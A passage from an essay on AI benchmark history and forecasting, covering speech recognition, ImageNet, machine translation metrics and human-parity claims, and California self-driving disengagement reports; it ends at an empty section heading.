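The official transcripts also contained errors. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist check them against the recordings. Most corrections were to contractions, because a conversion program had always changed "I'm" to "I am", whatever the speaker had said. With corrected transcripts and fairer scoring rules, the record error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3% without any change to the recogniser. That drop of two percentage points is twenty times the margin by which Microsoft's system had beaten the transcribers.

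The corrections make the 2016 result hard to interpret, but they strengthen the case that machines later outperformed people on this test. Faria and colleagues also sent the calls to commercial transcription services. The most accurate service charged $2.75 a minute and had an error rate of 4.33% under the new scoring, almost twice that of the record system. Microsoft's commercial recogniser cost about three cents a minute and had an error rate of 4.50%.

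Other critics accepted the scores but doubted that they were a good measure of speech recognition in general. The essay *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) points out that the Switchboard test has only 40 conversations, all between native speakers of English. It compares the parity claim to judging a driverless car after a test in one town, on a sunny day without traffic.

Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, collected error rates for other kinds of speech:

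| Speech | Machine error rate |
|---|---|
| YouTube clips, 2022 | 10–14% |
| Podcasts with native speakers, 2020 | 14–18% |
| Non-native speakers | 32–59% on average |
| People with speech disorders | 78–89% |

These figures show that a score near 5% on Switchboard was a poor guide to the error rates many users would experience. Beaver gives no human error rates for the same recordings, so we can't tell from these figures how far machines were behind people.

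### Whisper and Moore's hours

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, is the closest thing to a test of Moore's projection. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the first version on 680,000 hours of internet audio and reported in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that it approached human accuracy and robustness. According to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a later version, large-v3, used more than 500 years of speech, which is at least 4.4 million hours. The first version's total falls within Moore's range of 600,000 to 800,000 hours, and large-v3's falls within his range of 3 to 10 million.

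*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared such systems with native speakers of British English. The test sentences were mixed with static or pub noise at several levels of loudness, and some of the speakers wore face masks. The sentences came without context, so listeners could not easily guess the next word. Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it equalled them. The listeners did better than the other systems, including Meta's wav2vec 2.0, which was trained on 960 hours of English.

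The match with Moore's numbers is less impressive than it looks. Together, his ranges run from 600,000 to 10 million hours with only one gap, so many different outcomes would have matched. He projected zero errors on news broadcasts, while Whisper equalled or beat people who also made errors in noise. Moore's lines were for hidden Markov models that transcribed one language, whereas Whisper is a neural network whose 680,000 hours of training data include many languages besides English.

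Whisper may also have needed fewer hours of speech than OpenAI used. Researchers later reached a 5.9% error rate on the Switchboard test, the same as Microsoft's transcribers, with only about 300 hours of Switchboard speech for training. The overlap in speakers probably helped, but matching a human score on this one benchmark did not require hundreds of thousands of hours. Training on more speech probably made recognisers more reliable across accents, microphones and kinds of noise, which Moore's lines did not measure.

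His comparison with human listening has proved more accurate. He estimated that machines would need 100 to 1,000 times as much speech as a person. The first version of Whisper was trained on 68 times as much speech as he estimated a ten-year-old has heard, and a later version, large-v3, on at least 440 times as much.

It is harder to say whether he was right that more data alone would not suffice, because Whisper used both a new method and far more data. As with the SAT solvers, one would need to test the old method with the new data, by training a 2003 recogniser on 680,000 hours of speech, which nobody seems to have done.

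### Where recognition stands

The best English speech recognisers now match or beat ordinary listeners in many conditions, including some that people find difficult. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues tested four systems on noisy recordings of people speaking a second language in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, and Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners. This is a large improvement on the error rates Beaver had collected for non-native speakers, though the recordings were different.

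A speech recognizer and a person can get the same score and still make different errors. Kim and colleagues found that Whisper's transcripts differed substantially from the listeners', especially in heavy noise. In Patman and Chodroff's tests, people who missed part of a sentence tended to write a fragment, while Whisper was more likely to fill the gap with words that made a grammatical sentence but were completely wrong. Word error rate does not reflect this difference, although a reader can notice a gap more easily than a fluent mistake.

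Performance also varies by language and acoustic conditions. In tests published in 2025, the largest Whisper model did slightly worse than people with normal hearing on unpredictable English sentences in noise. In German, it needed speech to be 4.9 decibels louder relative to the noise than human listeners did to get half the words right, and echoing rooms widened the gap. Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, describe performance in clean conditions as impressive but still consider reliability in difficult conditions an open concern, particularly when a system handles several languages.

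## Image recognition scores before and after 2012

Image recognition has a cleaner record than speech recognition because one annual contest scored every program on the same photographs by the same rule from 2012 to 2017. But the record contains only eight winning scores, starting in 2010, and the third was so much better than the first two that any forecast based on those two would have been wrong.

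### Twenty categories, then a thousand

PASCAL VOC, a yearly challenge that ran from 2005 to 2012, set the format for later image recognition challenges. Its organisers published labelled photographs of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, sofas and buses. Programs had to name the objects in new photographs (classification) or draw a box around each one (detection). In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built a much larger successor. The first ImageNet challenge, in 2010, had 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, compared with 19,737 images in that year's PASCAL VOC. From 2012 ImageNet's categories included 120 breeds of dog, which PASCAL VOC had grouped into a single category.

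The photographs came mostly from internet search engines. Paid online workers checked whether each one showed the object searched for, and several had to agree before the organisers accepted it. Each team trained its program on about 1.2 million labelled images. The program then labelled at least 100,000 new images, for which the organisers held the correct labels.

Each image had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple would be marked wrong if the label was "strawberry". The organisers therefore allowed five answers per image, and top-5 error counts only the images for which none of the five matches the label.

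Besides top-5 error, the ImageNet challenge's organisers tried two other measures. One counted only the first answer, and the other penalised near misses, such as the wrong breed of dog, less than more serious mistakes. All three measures ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

The table's figures up to 2014 come from the organisers. The 2015 score comes from *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), and the last two scores come from ImageNet's results pages. The numbers of entries come from *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

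| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from previous year | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | 35 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 25% | 115 |

The first three scores are less comparable than the rest. In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, removing ones such as "New Zealand beach", and in 2012 they replaced 90 more to make room for dog breeds. The classification data did not change after 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable because the size of the task stayed the same.

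### A back-test from two or three results

After the 2011 contest, a forecaster might have tried to predict when programs would match a person. The usual human reference is an error rate of 5.1%, which nobody measured until 2014, so this back-test uses one figure that the forecaster could not have had.

The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in a year. A straight line through the two results needs another (25.8 − 5.1) / 2.4 ≈ 8.6 years and first drops below 5.1% at the 2020 contest. If errors instead shrink by a constant percentage, each year's rate is 25.8 / 28.2 ≈ 0.915 of the one before. The wait is then

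ln(5.1 / 25.8) / ln(0.915) ≈ 18 years

and the curve passes the human reference at the 2030 contest. The next table repeats the calculation with more results, using the best-fitting line through the error rates or their logarithms.

| Results used | Straight line | Constant percentage fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 and 2011 | 2020 | 2030 |
| 2010 to 2012 | 2015 | 2017 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 2015 | 2016 |

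The first published result below 5.1% came in February 2015, and the first winning entry below that level came in December. Adding one data point therefore changed the forecasts from 5 and 15 years late to either correct or 2 years late.

The straight line's correct date is little reason to trust it, because the line fitted to the first three results gives an error rate slightly below zero for the 2015 contest, when the winner's error rate was 3.57%. The percentage curve has a believable shape, but it falls by 24% a year, while the actual error rate fell by about 40% a year between 2012 and 2015.

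Two results are an even weaker basis for a forecast than the dates suggest. Both curves fit any two points perfectly, so the results can't show which shape is right, and small accidents can change the slope a lot. In 2010 the runner-up, XRCE, had an error rate of 33.6%. If the NEC team had not entered that year, the winning error rate would have fallen by 7.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2011 instead of 2.4. The straight line would then have given a date of 2014, and the percentage curve 2018.

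The new categories add a similar uncertainty. If they made the 2011 test one percentage point easier, the underlying improvement was 1.4 points and the straight line gives 2026. If they made it one point harder, the line gives 2018.

A forecast from a short series can also be too optimistic. In 2013 ImageNet added a detection contest scored by mean average precision, which is highest when a program finds every object without false alarms. The winning score rose from 23% in 2013 to 44% in 2014. A straight line through those two results passes 100% in 2017, but that year's winner scored 73%.

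The organisers could trace part of that first jump to its causes because one team's 2013 program was still available. It scored 22.6% when trained on the 2013 data and 26.3% when trained on the larger 2014 set, while the team's improved 2014 program scored 32.0% when trained on that same set. Better methods therefore raised this team's score more than the extra data did, but a forecaster who had only the winning scores could not have known that.

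### Whether AlexNet broke the trend

AlexNet's error rate of 16.4% in 2012 was almost ten points lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. Earlier winners had fed hand-designed visual features into a statistical classifier. AlexNet was a large neural network, trained on graphics chips, that learned its features from the pixels.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's improvement in years of earlier progress. The error rate had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so a fall of 9.4 points would have taken about four years. AlexNet achieved it in one, which put it three years ahead. Using the logarithm of the error rate instead puts it four years ahead, and using the reciprocal puts it six years ahead. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, so AlexNet did not qualify by any of these measures.

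The calculation has the same weakness as the back-test because it takes the earlier rate of progress from one pair of contests. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the earlier trend is "entirely ambiguous". If NEC had not entered in 2010, AlexNet would have been only about two months ahead of the straight line. The study is good evidence that these data cannot establish a ten-year jump, but it does little to show that the jump was small.

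Other people saw a clear break in 2012. A press article, *Helping robots see the big picture*, says machine vision improved only incrementally until then. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots the contest entries and shows the one or two neural networks of 2012 far above the ceiling that older methods seemed to have reached. Individual teams' results give mixed support for such a ceiling. XRCE won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8% and had a rate of 27.1% in 2012, but ISI, a University of Tokyo team, cut its error rate from 36.0% to 26.2% without a neural network. The extra dog breeds may also have made the 2012 test harder.

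The later results suggest that the pace of improvement changed, and that this mattered more than AlexNet's initial jump. AlexNet reduced the error rate by 36%, compared with 9% the year before, and the winners of 2014 and 2015 made even larger percentage reductions. Most teams had switched to neural networks by 2013, when the number of entries almost tripled. A forecaster who treated AlexNet as a single lucky jump and expected reductions of 9% a year to resume would have predicted an error rate of 12.6% for 2015.

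Probably no one could have predicted the change from the scores, because the older methods had produced all of them. There were hints in the computing power and data available for training neural networks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, recalls in *Helping robots see the big picture* that in the 1980s researchers had neither the computers nor the data to train them. By 2012 graphics chips supplied the computing power, and the contest had helped cause the break in its own trend by supplying more than a million labelled images.

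### Forecasts from the time

CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten categories. Andrej Karpathy, a computer vision researcher, labelled 400 of them himself and got about 94% right, compared with about 80% for the best program at the time (Karpathy, 2011, *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*). In April 2011 he thought it would be hard for programs to pass 80%, and guessed that they might eventually reach 85 to 90%.

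In a 2015 update he called this prediction "way off", because programs had reached 95%. He had based it on the best method at the time and on his impression that the training set was too small to cover everything in the test. Like Davis's plateaus, the prediction did not allow for a better method.

Karpathy (2012) was gloomier in his next forecast, *The state of Computer Vision and AI*. He discussed a photograph in which President Obama presses his foot on a scale while a man weighs himself and onlookers laugh. To get the joke, a viewer needs to know how scales work, what the man can see and how people feel about their weight. Karpathy concluded that the field was "very, very far" from this kind of understanding. He suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

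Karpathy wrote this in October 2012, the year of AlexNet's win. His view is consistent with that result, since labelling a photograph is a much smaller task than explaining it. In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) looked back on the contest they had helped to found and used a similar prank with a scale to illustrate what remained to be done. Karpathy's forecast is hard to score because he gave no date. In 2023 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 by having it explain why pictures were funny. GPT-4 had no body, which counts against his guess that such a system would need one.

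The organisers made two forecasts in 2014. They called their data "far from saturated", because the best result for each category ranged from 59% to 100% correct, with "hook", "water bottle" and "velvet" among the hardest. They also expected that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to outperform programs. The second forecast came true within months, and the classification contest lasted only three more years.

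### One person's 5.1%

The human reference error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, Karpathy. He built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and the labeller chose five categories. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) explains that he first considered using paid online workers and then students, but the task proved too hard. Even his lab colleagues had error rates of 13 to 15% with a list cut to about 100 categories.

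So he practised on 500 images himself and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. A second labeller practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%.

With 1,500 images, the 95% range around Karpathy's error rate runs from about 4.0 to 6.2%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result below his. The difference amounts to two or three images in a sample of 1,500. The paper cautioned that the result did not mean machines saw better than people in general.

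The kinds of error matter as much as the number. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of Karpathy's mistakes to fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, and 24% to not realising that the right category was on the list. These mistakes reflect limits of specialist knowledge and memory more than of sight. GoogLeNet more often made errors on small or thin objects and on photographs with colour filters, which Karpathy seldom got wrong. Including fewer dog breeds in the contest would have changed the human score and probably delayed parity.

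Karpathy made the same objection in February 2015. "Human accuracy is not a point", he wrote, because people can trade effort for accuracy. He estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit. The choice of person moves the date of parity by several years:

| Human reference | Error rate | First winner below it |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's colleagues, little training | 13–15% | 2013 |
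| Second labeller | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Group of dedicated experts (his estimate) | 3% | 2016, by 0.01 points |
| Optimistic limit (his estimate) | 2% | None by 2017 |

The M Tank's *A Year in Computer Vision* (2017) says that programs had probably outperformed a group of trained people. That may be right, but nobody had tested such a group on the whole task. The closest evidence comes from 204 images that both labellers had seen. Both were wrong on 2.4% of them, but a real group would also have to decide whose answer to use when members disagreed.

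### Retests and saturation

By 2016 the leading teams' scores were nearly identical. ImageNet's results page for that year shows the top nine teams within half a percentage point of each other, and the top three within about 50 images out of 100,000. In 2017 nine of the eleven teams beat Karpathy's score. The organisers then ended the classification contest and passed the localisation and detection contests to the data science website Kaggle. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the classification contest's job as essentially done.

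Once scores were near saturation, it was unclear whether the late gains were real, because researchers had tuned programs to the same images for years and might have been fitting their quirks. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues tested this by collecting new images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images, but programs that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a wider margin. The progress was therefore real, but the level of the scores depended heavily on which images the organisers had happened to collect. This makes it harder to forecast when a program will reach a human score, because the forecast depends on that level.

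The labels were also a problem. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only 5 wrong labels in 1,500, but many images had one label when several would have been reasonable. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues gathered more careful labels that allowed for several correct answers, and found that the gains of recent programs were substantially smaller when measured with them. Some of the late improvement had apparently come from learning which of several correct labels the original procedure tended to assign.

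Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues repeated the human comparison the same year with better labels and five trained people. Only the newest programs matched the best of the five. The people did equally well on the original images and on Recht's, but every program did worse on Recht's. By this stricter standard, programs reached parity with people in about 2020, the date predicted by extending a straight line through the first two results. The agreement is a coincidence, but it shows that a forecast can be exactly right or five years off depending on how researchers later measure human performance.

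In the vision tests of 2025 and 2026, models mostly answer questions about pictures instead of labeling them. MMMU, on which developers of large models often report scores, consists of college-level questions with diagrams, charts or photographs. A model can score higher by reading the picture better or by knowing more about a subject such as chemistry, so MMMU measures visual ability less directly than top-5 error did.

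## Machine translation scores and human judgements of quality

A sentence has many acceptable translations, whereas an image in the ImageNet contest had one official label. The record of progress in machine translation therefore depends on how people judged quality, or on how programs scored it in their place. The earliest forecast in the field came from a demonstration at which nobody measured quality.

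### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, an IBM 701 computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists, officials and reporters. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, said it was not yet possible to put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation in important fields of several languages might well be an accomplished fact (*Electronic Translation*, Journal of the Franklin Institute, 1954). IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a computer designed for translation within three to five years, according to a press account reproduced by Hutchins (1994).

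The program had a dictionary of 250 words and endings, and six rules. One rule reversed the Russian *gyeneral mayor* to produce "major general". The rules depended only on neighbouring words and selected between at most two English meanings. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how closely the team had fitted the sentences to the program. Most came from organic chemistry and repeated a few patterns with different nouns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal". No sentence was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. The sentences on other topics impressed reporters more, but the team had written dictionary entries specifically for them.

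Dostert estimated that technical literature in general might need as many as 100 rules, and one newspaper reported that these would cover 20,000 words. The vocabulary would grow 80-fold while the rules grew only 17-fold. The demonstration gave no evidence for those estimates, because every sentence in it obeyed the rules. Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, and its researchers abandoned the 1954 coding after examining it for a few months.

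### ALPAC's reply

After US government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years, they had the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) review the results. Its 1966 report printed several programs' translations of a Russian text on space biology. One program, essentially a later Georgetown system, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets" and left many words in Russian. ALPAC pointed out that the sentences in the 1954 demonstration were more readable. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid because the 1954 sentences were a showcase and the later ones were ordinary scientific prose. He is right, but the gap between them shows that the showcase was a misleading basis for a forecast.

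ALPAC also measured how much human work the machines saved. In its own small experiment, correcting machine output took as long as translating from scratch. At the US Air Force's translation centre, machine translation with human correction cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $40 for the centre's own translators and $33 for outside contractors.

The committee thought it "very unlikely" that machine translation would arrive quickly. According to Nelson (1967), it saw no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text. This forecast has proved much more accurate than Dostert's, although it gave no date. Victor Yngve, whom ALPAC consulted, was convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible some day, but said nobody knew when researchers would acquire the necessary knowledge.

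### How BLEU works

For decades, measuring translation quality meant paying people to read translations. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, which compares a machine's output with one or more human translations, called references. It counts how many of the machine's single words also occur in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a program gains nothing by writing "the the the". If p1 to p4 are the four shares of matching sequences, then

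BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output. People usually multiply the final score by 100.

Take a sentence from the 1954 demonstration, "The price of potatoes is determined by the market", as the reference. Suppose a machine writes "The price of potatoes is set by the market". Eight of its nine words match, as do six of its eight pairs, four of its seven triples and two of its six four-word sequences:

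BLEU = 100 × (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) ≈ 60

The translation is good but loses 40 points for using a synonym. The incorrect translation "The price of potatoes is determined by the weather" would score 86, because an error in the last word breaks fewer sequences. Every word sequence in the output "The price of potatoes" matches the reference, but the brevity penalty of e^(1 − 9/4) reduces its score to 29.

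Papineni's team designed BLEU for whole test sets, where the counts come from hundreds of sentences and many chance errors in scoring single sentences cancel out. That is often good enough for a developer checking whether a day's change helped, but forecasting requires more of the score.

### Why BLEU trends give no date

On a widely used English-French test set from 2014, the best reported scores were about 37 in 2014, 41 in 2016 and 46 in 2018, a steady rise of about two points a year. Someone could easily have extended this trend, but there is no obvious target score. Even a perfect translation scores below 100 if its wording differs from the reference.

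A human translator's BLEU score doesn't provide a fixed human level, because it depends on how many reference translations the testers use. Papineni and colleagues scored the same translator on the same sentences and got 25.7 with two references and 34.7 with four. That nine-point difference equals more than four years of progress at the English-French rate. Scores also depend on how testers split text into words and punctuation. Matt Post compared common settings in 2018 and found differences of up to 1.8 points for identical output.

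Test sets also change. The yearly contest WMT, which began in 2006 and is now the Conference on Machine Translation, uses new texts each time so that programs can't have seen them. This is good practice for ranking programs, but a rise in the winning BLEU score may mean only that the year's news was easier to translate. To avoid this problem, NIST, which also ran the speech tests, had returning teams translate the same hidden texts in 2008 and 2009. Grace used this comparison, for Arabic and Chinese into English, as a measure of progress in translation. It holds the test fixed but covers only one year, so it is as weak a basis for a forecast as the first two ImageNet contests.

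BLEU agreed well with human judges when a contest included both good and terrible systems, since almost any score can separate those. It agreed much less well among strong systems, which became a more serious problem as systems improved. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues reported that the entry human judges had ranked first in NIST's 2005 Arabic-English evaluation came sixth by BLEU. People who knew only English had edited that entry, and apparently made it better without making it more like the reference translations. In 2020 Nitika Mathur and colleagues showed that a few very bad systems can make an automatic score look far more reliable than it is.

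Newer automatic scores, produced by neural networks trained on human ratings, have reduced this problem but not removed it. In 2025 WMT's organisers published an early ranking based on such scores. They warned that it might favour systems that use similar scores to choose among candidate translations (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in that ranking for all but one language pair. Human raters then placed it considerably below the best systems, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

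### Google's ratings in 2016

Automatic scores could not show when machines translated as well as people, so companies that wanted to compare the two had to ask human raters. In 2016 Google switched from a system that pieced together stored phrases to a neural network. For each language pair, raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale of 0 to 6.

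| Language pair | Old system | Neural system | Human translators | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

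The gains are large, and Google did not claim full parity. But the last column is a poor basis for a forecast, because it depends on how well the human translators did. Their Chinese-English translations scored 4.64, lower than the old system's French-English output. Had they been better, the same neural system would have closed a smaller share of the gap. The sentences were also fairly simple, and raters saw them without the surrounding text.

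Google's team also found a clear case in which BLEU rose but human ratings did not. They trained an English-French system further to directly increase a score similar to BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 40.4 to 41.2. In a separate human evaluation, its rating went from 4.46 to 4.44, while human translations received 4.82.

### Microsoft's parity claim and the replies

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations. The team used 2,001 sentences from WMT's 2017 test and commissioned new professional translations. Bilingual crowd workers compared each translation with the Chinese sentence and scored it out of 100. The system and the professionals both averaged about 69.

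The system's BLEU score on this test was about 28. Google's English-French system had scored 41 and still translated less well than people, so a BLEU score is a poor measure of how close a system is to human quality.

Two groups soon re-examined Microsoft's published translations. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk suspected that judging isolated sentences hid the machine's weaknesses. A program that translates one sentence at a time may give a company two different names in one article, even though each sentence looks fine by itself. The three researchers asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles. All the articles had originally appeared in Chinese. Each row of the table is based on about 200 judgements.

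| Question and text shown | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Better meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Better English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Better English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When professional raters judged meaning one sentence at a time, the machine's lead was small enough to be due to chance, so this part of Microsoft's result still held. That result did not hold when they read whole articles. When they judged the quality of the English, they preferred the human version even for single sentences.

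Antonio Toral and colleagues examined the origin of the Chinese test sentences, about half of which had been translated from English news for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original language, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back into English. When Toral's team used only sentences originally written in Chinese and let raters see the surrounding text, the raters judged the human translations significantly better than the machine's. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and distinguished more sharply between human and machine output.

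That last finding matters because many evaluations have used crowd workers. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier reports that crowd workers tend to favour literal machine translations and mark down human ones that depart from the reference, though skilled translators often avoid the obvious wording.

Hassan and colleagues had met their stated definition, but the test was narrow, as it was for Microsoft's claim about telephone speech. A forecaster who predicted "human parity by 2018" could have judged the prediction right or wrong, depending on whether the raters read sentences or articles.

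### Seconds of editing per word

In 2022, the Italian company Translated proposed measuring machine translation quality by the time its translators spend correcting machine suggestions, which its software records. This method needs no reference translations or rating scales. The company reported that the average time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022, based on about two billion edits by 136,000 translators. Checking another professional's translation takes about one second per word, so Translated treated that as the point at which machine output would be as good as human work.

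Measuring editing time per word returns to the question ALPAC studied, with far more data. Unlike BLEU scores, editing times can be compared directly with human performance and have a clear economic meaning. The company described the decline as surprisingly linear and expected the average to reach one second per word within several years. Press reports recast this forecast as a prediction of a "singularity" by the end of the decade.

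The date when average editing time reaches one second depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the two reported figures falls by 0.21 seconds a year and reaches one second in late 2026. If editing time instead shrinks by a constant percentage, about 8% a year, it reaches one second in late 2030. If only the time above one second shrinks proportionally, since even a flawless translation has to be read, the average never reaches one second and is still about 1.35 seconds in 2030. This third curve seems the most realistic as the average nears one second, when a few difficult passages take up most of the remaining editing time.

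Translated sells both translation and machine translation software, so it had an interest in announcing rapid progress. It also chose the data and the target. Editing time can fall without better machine output if the editing software improves, the texts get easier, or translators learn to work faster because they are paid by the word. The company's figures can't separate these causes from better machine output. They also come from translators who accepted this kind of work, who may be faster at it than average.

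The date given by Translated's straight-line projection has now arrived. Some developers report that editing is often unnecessary. According to an abstract in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference*, 70 to 98% of segments on an industrial benchmark were ready to publish without editing. That figure comes from the system's makers and counts segments rather than seconds of editing, so it cannot confirm Translated's projection. It does suggest that the company was right about the direction of progress and perhaps roughly right about the pace. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2024 for translation at the level of an untrained bilingual person, and they were probably not far off either.

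### Human translators in the WMT rankings

WMT provides better evidence on quality, because its organisers often enter human translations and have raters score them the same way as machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the results from years in which expert annotators marked and classified every error. The table adds the organisers' 2025 findings and an analysis of the 2026 ratings from *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026).

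| Contest | How human translations ranked |
|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | First in five of six language pairs, 12th of 16 in the other |
| 2024, English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two translations) |
| 2024, English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024, Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |
| 2025 | In the top group in 6 of 15 language pairs |
| 2026 | First overall if translated from scratch |

Between 2023 and 2024 the best machines overtook the human translations that WMT used, at least in these language pairs and as judged by raters much more careful than Microsoft's crowd workers. Annotators found at least one error in 19 to 87% of the human translations' segments, depending on the language pair. The human translation that placed 12th in 2023 was for Chinese to English, the pair in which Microsoft had claimed parity five years earlier. Annotators found errors in 87% of its segments, so beating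 it is a much weaker achievement than beating a good translator.

The test had changed by the time of the apparent reversal in 2026. In 2025 the organisers began selecting difficult texts because they had concluded that the old tests were too easy. By 2026 most of the documents came with a video or a screenshot, and raters judged the translations against those instead of the text alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 points out of 100 on text-only documents and 74.7 on the others. For videos, the supplied text was an automatic transcript, so a system that relied on it could repeat the speech recogniser's mistakes. The overall ranking is only a rough guide, because human translations appeared in only six of the 16 language pairs and the systems' scores do not all come from the same documents.

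Another 2026 entry consisted of machine translations that people had corrected. It ranked eighth of 44, behind six of the participating systems, when every segment counted equally, and second when every document did. The rankings differ because a video counted as one segment, while a software document could contain 37. If corrected text can rank below uncorrected output from other systems, time spent editing no longer reliably shows that the machine translation needed editing.

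Automatic scores still differ from human ratings of translations written by people. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that evaluated the same contest's entries without reference translations. It gave the corrected translations the best average rank, 1.3, and those people had written from scratch an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table. Its developers suggested that it might be rewarding polish or penalising the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch. They left the question to the human raters, who ranked the from-scratch translations first.

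## Self-driving test reports and forecasts of driverless cars

A company that tests self-driving cars on public roads chooses where to drive and counts its own failures, whereas every system in a translation contest gets the same texts and outside raters score the results. California made companies report their failure counts from 2014, and for more than ten years these reports were the best-known public record of progress towards driverless cars.

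### What companies had to report

Most test cars carried a safety driver, a trained person who could take over at any moment. A disengagement occurred when the automated mode switched off, either because the technology failed or because safety required the driver to take control immediately. Each company reported its disengagements and the miles its cars had driven in automated mode once a year.

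The reports left out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulations, as well as all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers for driverless rides. The California Department of Motor Vehicles did not intend the reports for comparing companies, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

Companies also had to decide for themselves what safety required. A driver who brakes because a cyclist looks unsteady may have prevented a crash or interrupted a car that would have avoided the cyclist anyway. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2016. Volkswagen attributed every disengagement to the car. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, attributed half to the car and half to the driver. Bosch and Cruise, a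 General Motors subsidiary, classed all of theirs as planned tests.

Totals across companies are hard to interpret. Harris calculated in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that a self-driving car failed about every three hours in California in 2016. That average describes neither Bosch nor Waymo. In Banerjee and colleagues' data for that year, Bosch had 59% of the disengagements but drove 0.15% of the miles, while Waymo had 5% of the disengagements and drove 97% of the miles.

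### Miles between disengagements

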